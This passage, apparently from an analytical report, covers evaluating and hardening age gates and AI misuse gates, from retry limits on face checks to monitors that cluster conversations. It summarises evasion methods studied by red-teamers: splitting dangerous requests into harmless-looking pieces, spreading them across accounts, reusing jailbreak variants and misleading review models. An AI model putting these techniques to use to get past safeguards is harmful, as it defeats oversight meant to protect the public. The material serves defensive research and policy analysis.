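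*The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (2025) applies similar reasoning to people who fail. Someone who can't reach the threshold has no reason to change anything, so the method collects the true status of rejected people near the threshold. A company could also look for an unusual number of accounts just above the threshold, a sign of adaptation that requires no labels. But Ebrahimi and colleagues found that people who misjudge a rule stop short of the threshold or go well past it, so the accounts would be more spread out if the threshold were secret.

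Learning only from clean data can also be slow. In Harris and colleagues' method, the number of extra mistakes includes a factor that grows exponentially with the number of signals. If users can change their signals by half of the largest possible amount, that factor is roughly a thousand for ten signals. For smaller populations, Harris and colleagues suggest accepting everyone for a fixed period, when nobody has a reason to game the gate, and learning from those users. A company might do that before launching an age gate but couldn't do it with dangerous requests.

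*Online Strategic Classification With Noise and Partial Feedback* (Zhao, Mao and Liang, 2025) covers the case where users change their signals, the company learns outcomes only for the users it accepts, and some of those outcomes are wrong. The paper's algorithm still converges to the best possible linear rule. Its total excess loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of users, so a hundred times as many users would cause only about ten times as much excess loss.

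This result is encouraging for lenders, who eventually see which borrowers repay. A company running a safety gate doesn't get even that feedback. If its age check accepts a fifteen-year-old, nobody reports the mistake, so the company has to find out for itself.

### Random audits

The most direct way to measure a gate after users have changed is to check a random sample of accounts or requests, whatever the gate decided. Companies are often tempted to check only suspicious cases because they expect to find violations there. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that insurers who investigate only the most suspicious claims can form a wrong picture of fraud. It recommends choosing claims at random but giving more suspicious ones a higher chance of selection, so that ordinary-looking claims are sometimes checked too.

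*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a study of labels that AI models assign for statistical research, shows how many errors can go unnoticed among unflagged cases. In one dataset of job postings, the model missed about 22 cases for every one it wrongly flagged. Checking only the flagged postings would have found none of these misses, which caused 91% of the bias in the result.

An age gate needs a fairly large audit. In the first section's example, where the gate passes 12% of minors, only about 1.4% of the accounts that pass belong to minors. An audit of 1,000 of those accounts would find about 14, and chance could put the estimated false-pass rate from 6% to 17%. An audit of 10,000 would narrow the range to between 10% and 14%.

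For the misuse gate in the same example, about one in 79,000 passed requests is bad. The company would have to check about 240,000 of them at random for a 95% chance of finding a bad one. It can reduce the work by checking, say, one in ten borderline requests and one in 1,000 of the others, then counting each bad request it finds as 10 or 1,000. Well-disguised requests still have some chance of being found this way, but a single one found among the others adds 1,000 to the estimated total.

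People who refuse the check are a bigger problem than sample size. Suppose a company asks 1,000 users who passed as adults for proof of age. Of the 800 who comply, two turn out to be minors. The other 200 ignore the request or close their accounts, so the share of minors among the 1,000 could be anything from 0.2% to 20.2%. Minors have the strongest reason to refuse, but some adults also dislike showing identity documents, so the company can't assume that the 200 are all minors or all adults.

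Random age audits also intrude on privacy more than appeals do, because they ask for documents from people whom nobody suspects. An outside verifier like Persona would reduce the intrusion. Auditing for misuse means someone reads the private conversations of people who are almost all innocent. Removing names helps only partly, since people tell chatbots things that identify them. The audit can show whether an answer was dangerous, but not why the user wanted it.

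A company should train on some of the cases it audits, because only audited cases have labels that don't depend on the gate. It should keep the rest for measurement, because testing a model on cases it was trained on overstates its performance.

### Users whose status is already known

A cheaper method is to test the classifier on people whose age the company already knows. To measure false blocks, the company could use adults who have verified their age. OpenAI stops predicting users' ages once they have verified, but a company could still score the signals from before that point. Many of these adults verified because the gate had blocked them, so the classifier's error rate among them would be much higher than among adults in general.

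Teenagers who gave their real age at sign-up aren't hiding anything, so the rate at which the model would pass them without using that age reflects ordinary error. Suppose that rate is 5%, while a random audit suggests that 12% of all minors pass. The gap of seven percentage points is a rough estimate of how much evasion adds to false passes. It is rough because teenagers who tell the truth about their age may also differ from other minors in when and how they use a chatbot.

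A company could get better evidence by recruiting families for a study and following the same teenagers before and after a signal becomes public. Any change in behaviour then couldn't be due to different people using the product. But determined evaders are unlikely to join a study with their parents, and teenagers who know researchers are watching may behave better than usual. Few people would lose privacy, and they would have agreed to it, but the study would collect detailed records of children's lives.

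A company running a misuse gate rarely knows which users are malicious. It could ask verified nurses or toxicologists to share their ordinary questions, which would help measure false blocks, but it has no comparable group of confirmed poisoners to help measure how much misuse the gate misses.

### Test accounts

Testers can also create accounts with a known status and use them according to a script, as outside groups have done with teen accounts. Of these methods, test accounts protect privacy best, because they involve no real user's data. They can show that a weakness exists, but not how many people use it. As with the search method of Geary and colleagues, finding few weaknesses doesn't show that a gate is strong, since testers may be less inventive or less patient than the people they imitate. New accounts also lack the history that a gate is designed to look for in a real user's account.

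Scripted tests are especially useful because the scripts don't adapt to the gate. If a company runs the same tests every month and the results get worse, the model has got worse. If the results hold steady while random audits find more minors in the adult version, the users have changed, because either more of them are evading the gate or different people have joined. The company needs new scripts to look for new weaknesses, but it should keep running the old ones so it can compare results over time.

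### The cost of evasion

None of these methods gives much warning. A company can get some by estimating how much money, time and usefulness a user who should be blocked must currently give up to pass the gate. In the age gate example, halving the effort needed to change a score would raise false passes as much as doubling the value of passing did. A company that noticed the drop in effort could predict the rise in false passes before an audit found it.

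Skilled testers can record how long they take to get past the gate, and public price trackers like Cambridge's cover a few of the things that evaders buy. For a misuse gate, the company can also have experts grade how much the answers help testers whose requests pass. If disguising a request no longer makes the answer worse, the gate no longer hinders misusers, even if the false-pass rate hasn't changed yet.

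The estimate doesn't measure how many people are willing to pay that cost, and an average can hide an organised group that pays far less. It can also become outdated as soon as someone publishes an easier method. But it doesn't require identity documents or access to anyone's conversations, so a company can repeat it as often as it likes and save the intrusive audits for when the cost of evasion falls.

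## Age checks: identity fallback, repeated attempts and missing enforcement

Some accounts will always be hard to classify from behaviour alone. Instead of guessing, a company can send these users to a step-up check, such as the selfie or identity document that ChatGPT accepts. That helps only if the check is harder to fool than the behavioural signals and the company actually carries it out. Much of the evidence on this comes from Australia, which has barred people under 16 from holding accounts on major social media platforms since December 2025.

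### When a gate declines to decide

A classifier abstains when it makes no decision because it isn't confident enough. Alkarmi, Huang and Liu (2025), in *When In Doubt, Abstain*, study how this option affects gaming. Their designer announces a rule and a zone of doubt around it, and users then choose whether to change their signals. Each wrong decision costs the designer 1. Each undecided case costs *c*, perhaps because a person has to look into it:

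loss = Pr[wrong decision] + *c* × Pr[no decision].

The option can't hurt a designer who uses it optimally, since the designer could always shrink the zone to nothing. Whether it discourages gaming depends on users' reach, the largest change in score they find worthwhile. In the paper's worked example, true scores are spread evenly from −2 to 2, and everyone above 0 deserves to pass. The gate's threshold stays at 0, but the gate abstains on any score within *T* of it, so a user has to show a score of at least *T* to pass. If *c* is below one half, the best choice of *T* gives these results:

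| Users' reach | Undeserving users who pass, no abstention | Undeserving users who pass, with abstention | All users left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

With a reach of 1, the designer sets *T* at 1, and no undeserving user tries because none can get that far. With a reach of 3, half of them still get through, but they have to change their signals more than before. The average change among undeserving users rises from 1 point to 1.25, even though only half as many change their signals. With a reach of 5, everyone can jump over the zone, so abstaining achieves nothing. Abstention therefore deters gaming when signals are fairly hard to change, but may increase total gaming when they are easy to change.

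The fixed threshold makes abstention look better than it is. In this model, undecided users get no more than rejected ones, so the zone of doubt only raises the score needed for acceptance. With a reach of 1, an ordinary threshold of 1 would classify everyone correctly and leave nobody undecided. The designer's loss also leaves out the effort of deserving users, half of whom have to raise their scores to get above the zone.

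A step-up check gives users whose age is still uncertain another way to pass. In the age gate from earlier sections, a threshold of 2 lets in 16% of minors once they game the score, but half of all adults score below it. Suppose those adults can prove their age instead of changing their habits, and that the effort is a tenth of what passing is worth to them. The social burden, which is the average effort adults need to pass, then falls from 0.40 to about 0.05. The company can therefore set a strict threshold with little burden on adults, provided that minors can't get through the check too.

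### Why the number of attempts matters

A common step-up check estimates age from a picture of the user's face, and it makes mistakes. Suppose it wrongly passes a minor 10% of the time and wrongly fails an adult 10% of the time. If each attempt is independent of the others, a minor who tries *n* times passes at least once with probability

1 − 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Attempts allowed | Minors who pass at least once | Adults who fail every time |
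|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 1% |
| 3 | 27% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 10 | 65% | practically none |

A second attempt is easy to justify because it lets through nine in ten of the adults who failed the first. After the third attempt, more attempts let through almost no additional adults but continue to let minors through.

Retries can also let through minors whom the behavioural gate had stopped. With the threshold at 2, 84% of minors fail the behavioural gate. If all of them then take the check and use every attempt, the share of minors who pass rises from 16% to 24% with one attempt, 50% with five and 71% with ten. The false-pass rate with five attempts is the same as it was before the company raised the threshold.

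These figures are too pessimistic if errors are correlated, meaning that the same person tends to get the same result. A fifteen-year-old who looks nineteen today will probably look nineteen tomorrow. If the check always gave the same answer for the same face, only 10% of minors would ever pass, no matter how many times they tried. The true figure is probably somewhere in between. Suppose a tenth of minors look old enough to pass 82% of the time, while the rest pass 2% of the time. The average for a single attempt is still 10%, but only 19% pass within five attempts and 26% within ten.

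For a given average error rate, repeated attempts let the most minors through when errors are independent, as long as each person's chance of passing stays the same across attempts. But that chance may rise, because users can learn from failed attempts. If it starts at 10% and rises by three percentage points with each attempt, 58% of minors pass within five attempts.

Correlation also means that when a company rechecks people who have passed, the second check adds little evidence about those it wrongly passed the first time. In the example with two kinds of faces, 68% of the minors who fooled the check once would fool it again, compared with 10% if the errors were independent.

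*Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), eSafety's March compliance update, reports that some Australian platforms allowed more than ten attempts at the same age check, although good practice is no more than five. Some also let users repeat the same check whenever someone flagged them as possibly under 16. In eSafety's example, a 15-year-old named Jo passes a face check in December. Weeks later Jo's father reports the account, the platform asks for another age check, and Jo chooses the same one and passes again. Face estimation is good at recognising people much younger or older than 16 but makes more errors close to that age.

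At least one platform had invited users who said they were under 16 to take an age check, in case they had entered the wrong age. Most of these users really were under 16. If 100,000 of those under-16s took the check, a check with a 10% error rate would wrongly pass 10,000 of them on the first attempt alone.

eSafety thinks it likely that many children kept their accounts by retrying, but it doesn't count them, and the 10% used here is invented. On that assumption, even the recommended limit of five attempts would be generous. A company could instead allow two or three attempts and then require a different kind of check, whose errors are less likely to match those of the first. eSafety's guidance points the same way: when a platform has reason to suspect a user who has already passed one check, it should ask for a stronger one, such as a check based on a bank account or an identity document.

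### How many children kept their accounts

The Australian law requires platforms to take "reasonable steps" to prevent under-16s from having accounts, but it doesn't penalise children or parents. Platforms told eSafety that they had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025, and more than 300,000 others by March. iTnews' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* gives Meta's own count for the first year. One child may have several accounts, some of them unused, and these totals don't show how many under-16s' accounts remain.

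eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), published in July, is more informative because it follows the same children from before the ban. With Stanford University's Social Media Lab as its academic partner, the regulator surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16, and one parent of each, in November and December 2025. In March and April 2026 it surveyed 1,021 of these children again, along with their parents. The results cover the 803 who were still under 16. eSafety used quotas to make the sample broadly representative and reported a change only if chance alone would produce one that large less than 1% of the time.

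| Children aged 10 to 15 | Before the ban | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on any restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Had a YouTube account | 33.2% | 23.3% |
| Had a Snapchat account | 28.6% | 23.3% |
| Had a TikTok account | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| Had an Instagram account | 21.6% | 19.3% |
| Had a Facebook account | 12.4% | 11.2% |
| Used any restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |

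Account ownership fell by about a fifth, though the declines on Instagram and Facebook were not statistically significant. Roughly 37% of the children had an account in both surveys, 13% lost theirs and 5% gained one. Most of those who lost their accounts kept using a restricted platform without one. Since the ban covered the whole country, eSafety had no comparison group. The children were also a few months older by the second survey, which alone would probably have raised ownership slightly.

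Some activity may have moved to other services after the ban. The share of surveyed children using messaging services at least daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%, and more children used Reddit, which is itself a restricted platform. How often they used AI chatbots didn't change significantly.

Parents reported a larger fall in account ownership, from 49.7% before the ban to 31.3% after, when eSafety surveyed 898 parents of 8- to 15-year-olds in January and February. The two surveys may differ partly because they cover different ages and months, but parents may also have become less aware of their children's social media use. Among children who used social media, the share whose parents didn't know rose from 23.3% before the ban to 33.3% three months after it began. A company or regulator that relies on parents' reports to judge an age gate could therefore overestimate its success.

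eSafety scheduled a six-month survey for June and July 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. In late October, EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026) was still citing the three-month figures.

### Why they kept them

In the three-month survey, eSafety asked the 357 children who still had an account on a restricted platform how they had kept it. They could choose more than one answer.

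| Reason | Share of children |
|---|---|
| The platform hadn't asked them to confirm their age | 50.2% |
| The account listed their age as 16 or over | 37.1% |
| The platform's check got their age wrong | 18.2% |
| They used some other workaround | 12.0% |
| A parent helped them get round the restriction | 10.9% |
| They opened a new account after losing one | 8.5% |
| They hid their location | 7.4% |
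| A parent reported the account but the platform left it open | 4.1% |
| They appealed and got the account back | 2.5% |

The most common answer was that no check took place. The third describes ordinary error, though some of those children may have tried several times before the check erred in their favour. Four answers clearly describe active workarounds: using another method, getting a parent's help, opening a new account and hiding their location. Because children could choose more than one answer, the share who chose at least one of these four could be between 12% and 39%.

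A listed age of 16 or over is harder to interpret because the survey doesn't record when the children gave a false birth date. Giving one is the simplest kind of evasion, but some children may have done it years before the ban, to get past the age limit that applied then rather than the new gate. eSafety's compliance update describes a child who added two years to her age when she signed up at 12, so at 14 her account listed her as 16. eSafety also tells platforms not to rely on stated age alone, so they should have had another way to identify accounts like hers.

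Most of the failure was therefore probably not learned evasion, because many children faced no working gate that they could learn to evade. The evidence is imperfect, since children may play down their own part and can't know why a platform didn't ask them about their age. Some may not have been asked because they had already listed a false one.

Other surveys also suggest that strong checks were uncommon. In a study described by BMJ Group, 66% of under-16s with accounts reported encountering an age check, but the most common check only asked them to state their age. Only 13% to 27% reported uploading a selfie, so the study doesn't necessarily contradict eSafety's results. Between 15% and 19% reported using a fake account.

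AdNews' *Most under 16's remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) reports a survey by Pureprofile, a commercial data company, in which 31% of children had taken a face scan to check their age. Close to half of those children said they had passed as over 16. If these answers are accurate, the scan was unreliable for the children who took it, but more than twice as many had never taken one.

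eSafety suggests that workarounds were uncommon among Australian children because the children had little need for them, so the low rate is poor evidence of how many would evade a gate that worked. Once platforms start checking ages properly, children who have kept their accounts by doing nothing will have a reason to learn workarounds. The share who use them could then rise even as the total number of accounts falls.

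### Fifty accounts that nobody checked

Testers found more evidence of missing checks in July. KJR, the firm that had run the government's trial of age-check technology, opened 50 accounts on nine of the ten restricted platforms, giving the holder's age as 16. Kaye (2026) reported for Reuters that none of the nine ever asked for proof. The tenth platform, the Australian live-streaming service Kick, refused to open an account without proof of age. Kick said it was too new to have enough data to guess users' ages from their behaviour.

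The result is less damning than it sounds, because the platforms hadn't let in anyone they should have stopped. Sixteen-year-olds are allowed to have accounts, and the account holders were really testers. Meta objected that, under the regulator's guidance, platforms should ask for proof of age when a user's behaviour suggests they are under age or when someone reports them. It added that nobody could tell whether the test accounts had behaved like a younger child's.

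A platform probably treats most new accounts in much the same way, so the fifty accounts are also closer to nine observations than to fifty. The test still shows that a stated age of 16 was enough to open and keep an account on nine platforms, at least for a while. A 14-year-old giving the same false age could probably have opened one too.

Platforms may have improved since. Amanda Third, an academic who advised the original trial, told Reuters that platforms were always expected to start with accounts whose owners had said they were under 16. Around the middle of the year, they were expected to begin judging other users by their behaviour.

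The original trial tested the software on more than 1,000 school students and hundreds of adults, but it couldn't have shown how well the software would resist evasion. According to Colm Gannon, another adviser, people who wanted to discuss circumvention "kept on being told" that it wasn't part of the trial. Accuracy among people who cooperate helps estimate ordinary error, but it is a poor guide to how the check performs on people with a reason to fool it.

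### ChatGPT accounts that stayed adult

ChatGPT similarly has an age gate but does not always apply it. In tests published in October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, registered accounts as adults and used them repeatedly over many days. None of the accounts switched to the teen version, even when the testers told the chatbot that they were 13 and it acknowledged this.

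That is a failure of detection. Apart from registering as adults, the testers hid nothing, and they gave the chatbot about the clearest evidence of age that a user can put into words. OpenAI lists stated age and general topics among its signals, but an age mentioned in conversation apparently either doesn't reach the age model or carries too little weight. The model that answers messages and the one that classifies the account may not share that information.

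OpenAI would have some reason not to move an account because of one sentence, since the user could be an adult joking, writing dialogue for a novel or typing a question for a child. But a step-up check is designed for this kind of doubt. If a user says directly that they are 13, it would be reasonable to ask them to confirm their age, and a mistaken request would inconvenience an adult much less than a mistaken block with no appeal.

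The test doesn't measure adaptation, because nobody changed their behaviour based on what they had learned about the gate. It also can't give a false-pass rate comparable with the 12% reported in March, because accounts run by testers aren't a representative sample of minors' accounts.

The accounts may also have been too new. OpenAI has said a prediction can take up to two weeks. The Institute noticed a similar delay in another ChatGPT feature, which alerts parents when a teenager discusses subjects such as self-harm. Its testers got alerts only from accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics, and none from more than a dozen new accounts. If the age model also needs a long history, it may do better with the established accounts of real teenagers.

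### The dispute over stronger checks

eSafety's answer to weak checks is a series of increasingly strong ones. A platform starts with what it already knows, such as stated age and behaviour, and asks for more only when it has doubts. A spokesperson told Reuters that this approach has no single point of failure if platforms implement it correctly.

Whether a user must pass every check or only one matters as much as the number of checks. Suppose a minor has a 10% chance of fooling a face check and a 2% chance of fooling a document check, and that the errors are unrelated. The minor has a 0.2% chance of getting through if both checks are required, but an 11.8% chance if either is enough, which is higher than with the face check alone. A strong check therefore helps only if the company doesn't let a suspected minor fall back on a weaker one.

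The Australian government is also trying to strengthen enforcement against platforms that neglect age checks. In June, it proposed doubling the maximum fine to A$99 million and giving eSafety the power to demand board minutes and internal emails (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*). In October, the communications minister, Anika Wells, announced legal action against Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube (The News International, 2026, *Australia to sue 5 tech giants over under-16 social media ban*). These measures suit a problem caused mainly by missing checks, but they would do less where platforms run checks properly and children have learned to pass them.

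In a 2026 open letter, security and privacy researchers objected to age checks on grounds of privacy and exclusion. Proving one's age usually means disclosing other personal information. A passport, for example, also shows a name, a nationality and a face, and a large collection of stored passports is a target for theft. Reuters' *Teen social media ban clears first hurdle in Australia* (2025) reports that the head of the Australian government's trial thought the technology could work but said that some of the products collected too much data. Australian law also forbids platforms to rely on government identity documents alone.

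The exclusion objection is that some people who should pass a check can't. Some adults have no passport or driving licence, and some have faces that software misjudges. In the first section's example, the age gate wrongly blocks 45,000 adults per million accounts. If a document were the only way to appeal and 5% of those adults had none, 2,250 of them could never correct the mistake. The average burden would barely show this, since most of the others would need only a minute or two to appeal.

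eSafety says that wrongful blocking of people aged 16 or over doesn't appear to have been widespread on any platform. That is reassuring about the checks so far, but platforms had asked relatively few people for strong proof. Wrongful blocks could become more common as enforcement tightens, especially among 16- and 17-year-olds, whose faces are hard to tell from a 15-year-old's and who are less likely than adults to have a driving licence.

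AEI's *Is Australian social media age gating working* objects on different grounds, arguing that every available method either can be evaded or misclassifies people. This is true, but it is a weak argument against checking at all, because a check that stops most casual evaders can still be worthwhile. It is a stronger argument against demanding a document from everyone, because every honest user then gives up some privacy while the most determined minors may still get through.

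A company can address much of the privacy objection by asking for strong proof only when it has a specific doubt, and by using an outside verifier like Persona, which could tell the company only whether the user is old enough. Users still have to trust the verifier to delete their images. To exclude fewer people, the company needs at least one strong alternative to an identity document, such as a check through a bank, and a person to review cases the automatic methods can't settle.

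How much proof a company can fairly demand also depends on what happens to people who refuse. An adult who won't verify their age with ChatGPT keeps a restricted but usable service, but an Australian adult who refuses a platform's check can lose their account and its contacts and posts. A request for a passport therefore puts much more pressure on someone who could lose an account, and a mistake does them more harm.

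## Linking evidence across conversations and accounts

A misuse gate has to infer a user's purpose from how they use the product, and a single conversation often contains too little evidence. Someone can divide a dangerous project into ordinary-looking tasks across separate conversations, and a classifier that evaluates each conversation on its own can't detect the overall project.

Anthropic faced this problem in September 2025, when it detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into computer systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. Each task looked legitimate in isolation, and Anthropic detected the campaign from its sustained activity once it was already under way. At its peak, the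 group made thousands of requests, at several operations per second. Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the campaign's extent and banned accounts as it found them. It said it was also building systems to detect such operations earlier.

### Why a history helps

A company can catch more misuse if it keeps track of earlier flags, as an invented example shows. Suppose a classifier flags 10% of a misuser's requests, because each one looks almost ordinary, and 1% of other people's. If the company only refuses flagged requests, 90% of the misuser's requests get through. If it instead acts against any account that collects three flags, and each flag is independent of the others, it will act against the misuser's account after an average of 30 requests and against another user's account after an average of 300.

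| User | Chance of reaching three flags |
|---|---|
| Misuser, 30 requests from one account | 59% |
| Ordinary user, 30 requests | 0.3% |
| Ordinary user, 400 requests | 76% |
| Toxicologist whose honest requests get flagged 10% of the time, 30 requests | 59% |
| Misuser, 30 requests spread evenly over ten accounts | 1% |

A misuser is ten times as likely as an ordinary user to be flagged on any one request, but nearly 180 times as likely to collect three flags over 30 requests. To avoid collecting them, a misuser has to make the whole history look innocent, which takes more effort than disguising one request and probably makes the answers less useful. The total help someone has received is also more directly connected to the eventual harm than any single request, so it is a better causal feature.

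Heavy users reach three flags through volume alone, so the company would have to count flags within a fixed period or as a share of all requests. The rule also can't distinguish the toxicologist from the misuser, and it almost never catches a misuser who spreads requests across ten accounts. Because misusers are rare, most of the people it catches are still honest. If 100 of a million users are misusers and everyone sends 30 requests from one account, the rule catches 59 misusers and about 3,300 honest people. Three flags are therefore a good reason to review an account, but not a good reason to close it.

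### Testing a memory for each user

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured how much a user's history helps. They first needed better test questions, because two of Anthropic's models answered more than 99.9% of a leading set of misuse questions without refusing, which left almost no refusals for users to get around.

The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite existing questions into more dangerous ones. They kept a question only if several strong models agreed on the answer, a safety-trained model refused to give it, and weak models without safeguards usually got it wrong. This left 50 biology questions from 4,800 candidates, along with some on cybersecurity. They restrict access to the full set.

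They define the uplift a protected model gives a misuser as

Δ(*T*) = *r*<sub>attack</sub>(*T*) − *r*<sub>weak</sub>(*T*).

Here *r*<sub>attack</sub> is the share of questions in a set *T* that the misuser gets right with the protected model's help, and *r*<sub>weak</sub> is the share that a weak, unprotected model gets right alone. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the biology questions correctly when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. When it received the questions in harmless-looking pieces, the figure rose to 50.6%. The questions were multiple-choice, so guessing accounts for some of the correct answers.

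The pieces were hard to detect one at a time. The researchers measured detection by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so random guessing scores 0.5. Llama-Guard-3-8B, a small safety classifier, scored 0.60 on single pieces and 0.76 after training on examples of them.

The proposed defence keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests, however old they are. A second model reads them together and judges whether the user is harmful. If so, the system refuses all of the user's later requests. The history helped much more when a capable model read it. With Llama-3-70B, a larger general model, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86, while with the small classifier it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79.

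Keeping the most suspicious requests worked better than keeping the most recent ones, because harmless requests soon push harmful ones out of a short list of recent requests. But false alarms rose considerably for every classifier when harmful requests were only a small part of a user's history.

The users in this test were simulated, and even the harmless ones asked only about sensitive subjects. Most real chatbot users ask about other things, so the harmless ones should be easier to recognise. But misusers are much rarer in practice than in the test, so a larger share of the alarms would be false.

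### An account is not a person

This defence works only if the company can trace a person's requests to one stable identifier, such as an account. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that someone determined to misuse the service could use several accounts. They argue that this takes money and effort, that identity rules for payments could make it harder, and that switching between accounts may leave a detectable pattern. The protection depends on what an account costs, and there is very little where the only obstacle is phone verification that sells for about ten cents.

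The opposite problem arises when many people share one account. When a business builds a product on OpenAI's API, which lets software use OpenAI's models, its customers' requests can all reach OpenAI under the business's name. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* therefore asks businesses to give each end user a separate identifier. If suspicious activity passes a threshold and the business has no such identifiers, OpenAI may temporarily cut off the whole organisation. If the business does have them, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings.

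### Grouping similar requests from different accounts

A company can also look for related requests without knowing who sent them. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that does this as requests arrive. It handles each new request in four steps.

1. A standard monitor, which is a language model that reads only the current conversation, scores it for suspicion from 0 to 1.
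2. An embedding model turns the conversation into a vector, *e*<sub>*t*</sub>. This is a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. The system compares this vector with the centre, *c*<sub>*j*</sub>, of every existing cluster of conversations and finds the closest match, *j*\* = argmax<sub>*j*</sub> ⟨*e*<sub>*t*</sub>, *c*<sub>*j*</sub>⟩. If even the closest match is too weak, the conversation starts a new cluster. Otherwise it joins the matching cluster and shifts its centre slightly.
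4. If there is enough evidence, a second language model reads the current conversation together with the most suspicious related ones, then allows or refuses the request.

The fourth step happens when the current conversation looks suspicious by itself, though not suspicious enough to refuse outright. It also happens when the cluster contains several moderately suspicious conversations whose combined score passes a threshold, so the second model can examine the group even if no single conversation looks dangerous.

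Clustering makes linking new requests to earlier conversations fast enough for live use. With 100,000 earlier conversations in 1,000 clusters, the system makes 1,000 comparisons for each new request. Regrouping every conversation from scratch would take on the order of 10 billion comparisons.

### What the monitor caught

The researchers tested the monitor on simulated cyberattacks, each split across separate conversations and mixed into records of ordinary work by coding agents and web assistants. Harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones by 10 or 100 to 1. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any harmful request in it, so some caught attacks had already made progress.

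| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | With clustering | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | With clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard, stricter | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | With clustering, stricter | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The last two rows show that honest users would face fewer refusals with clustering. To catch 85% of attacks, the standard monitor would refuse about 2,450 of 27,200 harmless conversations (the size of one test stream), while the monitor with clustering would refuse about 1,170.

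The clustering monitor also caught attacks roughly 30% earlier than the standard monitor. In the slowest cases, harmful steps before detection fell from 37.2 with a standard monitor that caught 68.3% of attacks to 25.4 with a clustering monitor that caught 85.0%. Missed attacks counted at their full length, so part of this difference probably comes from catching more attacks rather than catching the same ones sooner. About 99% of requests took hardly any longer than with the standard monitor, but the rest had to wait for the second model.

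Brown, Bhargav and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. The table doesn't show this clearly, because its rows compare the monitors at different rates of false blocks. It does show that, at their less strict settings, both monitors caught a smaller share of attacks in the larger stream. This is probably because more harmless conversations land in each cluster and some look suspicious by chance.

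Real traffic would be even harder to monitor. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, there would be 100 times as many harmless conversations for each harmful one as in the larger test. At the lowest rate in the table, 1.47%, the monitor would refuse 14,700 of every million harmless conversations. The harmless records came mostly from ordinary programming and web tasks, so security professionals would probably get more false blocks than average.

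### Two months of adversarial testing

Six testers spent two months trying to get past successive versions of the monitor, with full access to its scores and clusters. They made more than 100,000 attempts across 2,985 sessions and 1,159 user IDs.

The researchers found two main weaknesses. Related requests were sometimes assigned to different neighbouring clusters, so each cluster took longer to collect enough evidence for a review. Ambiguous conversations also stayed in a cluster's memory for too long, which led the monitor to refuse too many harmless requests. To address these problems, the researchers compared each request with a set of related clusters instead of only the nearest one. They also removed duplicate evidence and showed the second model only the most suspicious examples.

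The monitor also caught repeated attempts at ordinary jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get round a model's safeguards. The testers tended to reuse variants of their earlier attempts, even after switching user IDs, and these variants were grouped together. As related activity built up across sessions, the monitor flagged a larger share of harmful requests. Within a single conversation, that share rose early on and then levelled off.

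It also caught 528 of 644 sessions in which testers tried to mislead the second model, and all 29 in which they split a task within one conversation. Since the testers were all trying to beat the monitor, these figures don't show how many honest users it would have refused. The researchers say that someone who works very hard to hide the connections between tasks can still get some of them done.

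Each kind of memory gives an evader more to hide. If a gate checks one conversation at a time, the evader only has to make each request look harmless. If the gate also keeps a history for each user, the requests have to look harmless together, unless the evader pays for more accounts to spread them across. Clustering makes extra accounts less useful because it can link similar requests from different accounts.

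### What companies do with the signals

Linking conversations requires keeping them for a while. Since June 2026, under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic has stored prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days. The change affected organisations that had arranged for Anthropic to keep nothing. As of November, the policy covers Claude Fable 5.2, among other models.

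Companies can respond to suspicious patterns in stages. On a help page about its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI describes extra automated checks for accounts with many recent requests that look risky in cybersecurity or biology. The checks can apply to every request from the account, whatever its subject, and end some time after the risky activity stops. OpenAI says a notice about these checks doesn't mean it has found a violation. API users whose activity passes a higher threshold can temporarily lose access, and can appeal if they need it back before a seven-day period ends.

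Another response is to pass the request to a weaker model. OpenAI lets users who are waiting for a check retry with a less capable model. Anthropic automatically switches flagged conversations with Claude Opus 5 or 5.5 to a less capable model, though users can switch back. This makes both kinds of mistake less serious. An honest user still gets an answer, and a misuser gets less help, provided the weaker model can't do the dangerous part well.

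Fortune (2026) reports that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent requests about building advanced AI to a weaker model without telling users, and that it made the switch visible after researchers complained. Hiding such a switch gives evaders less information about the gate. But honest users may then rely on worse answers without knowing why they are worse, and they can't object to a decision they don't know about.

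A third approach is to give more access to people with a legitimate need. OpenAI does this for security professionals through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, now called Daybreak. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI says that its classifiers refuse approved users less often, for example when they analyse malware or test fixes, but still block activities such as stealing passwords. Approval covers a particular person, service or project, and the most permissive tier requires a separate application.

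An identity check helps a misuse gate mainly by tying a history to a person. A verified user who loses access can't easily replace the account, so a ban is a real loss and earlier warnings still count. Verified accounts are also worth more to thieves, which helps explain why OpenAI requires approved users to protect their accounts against phishing.
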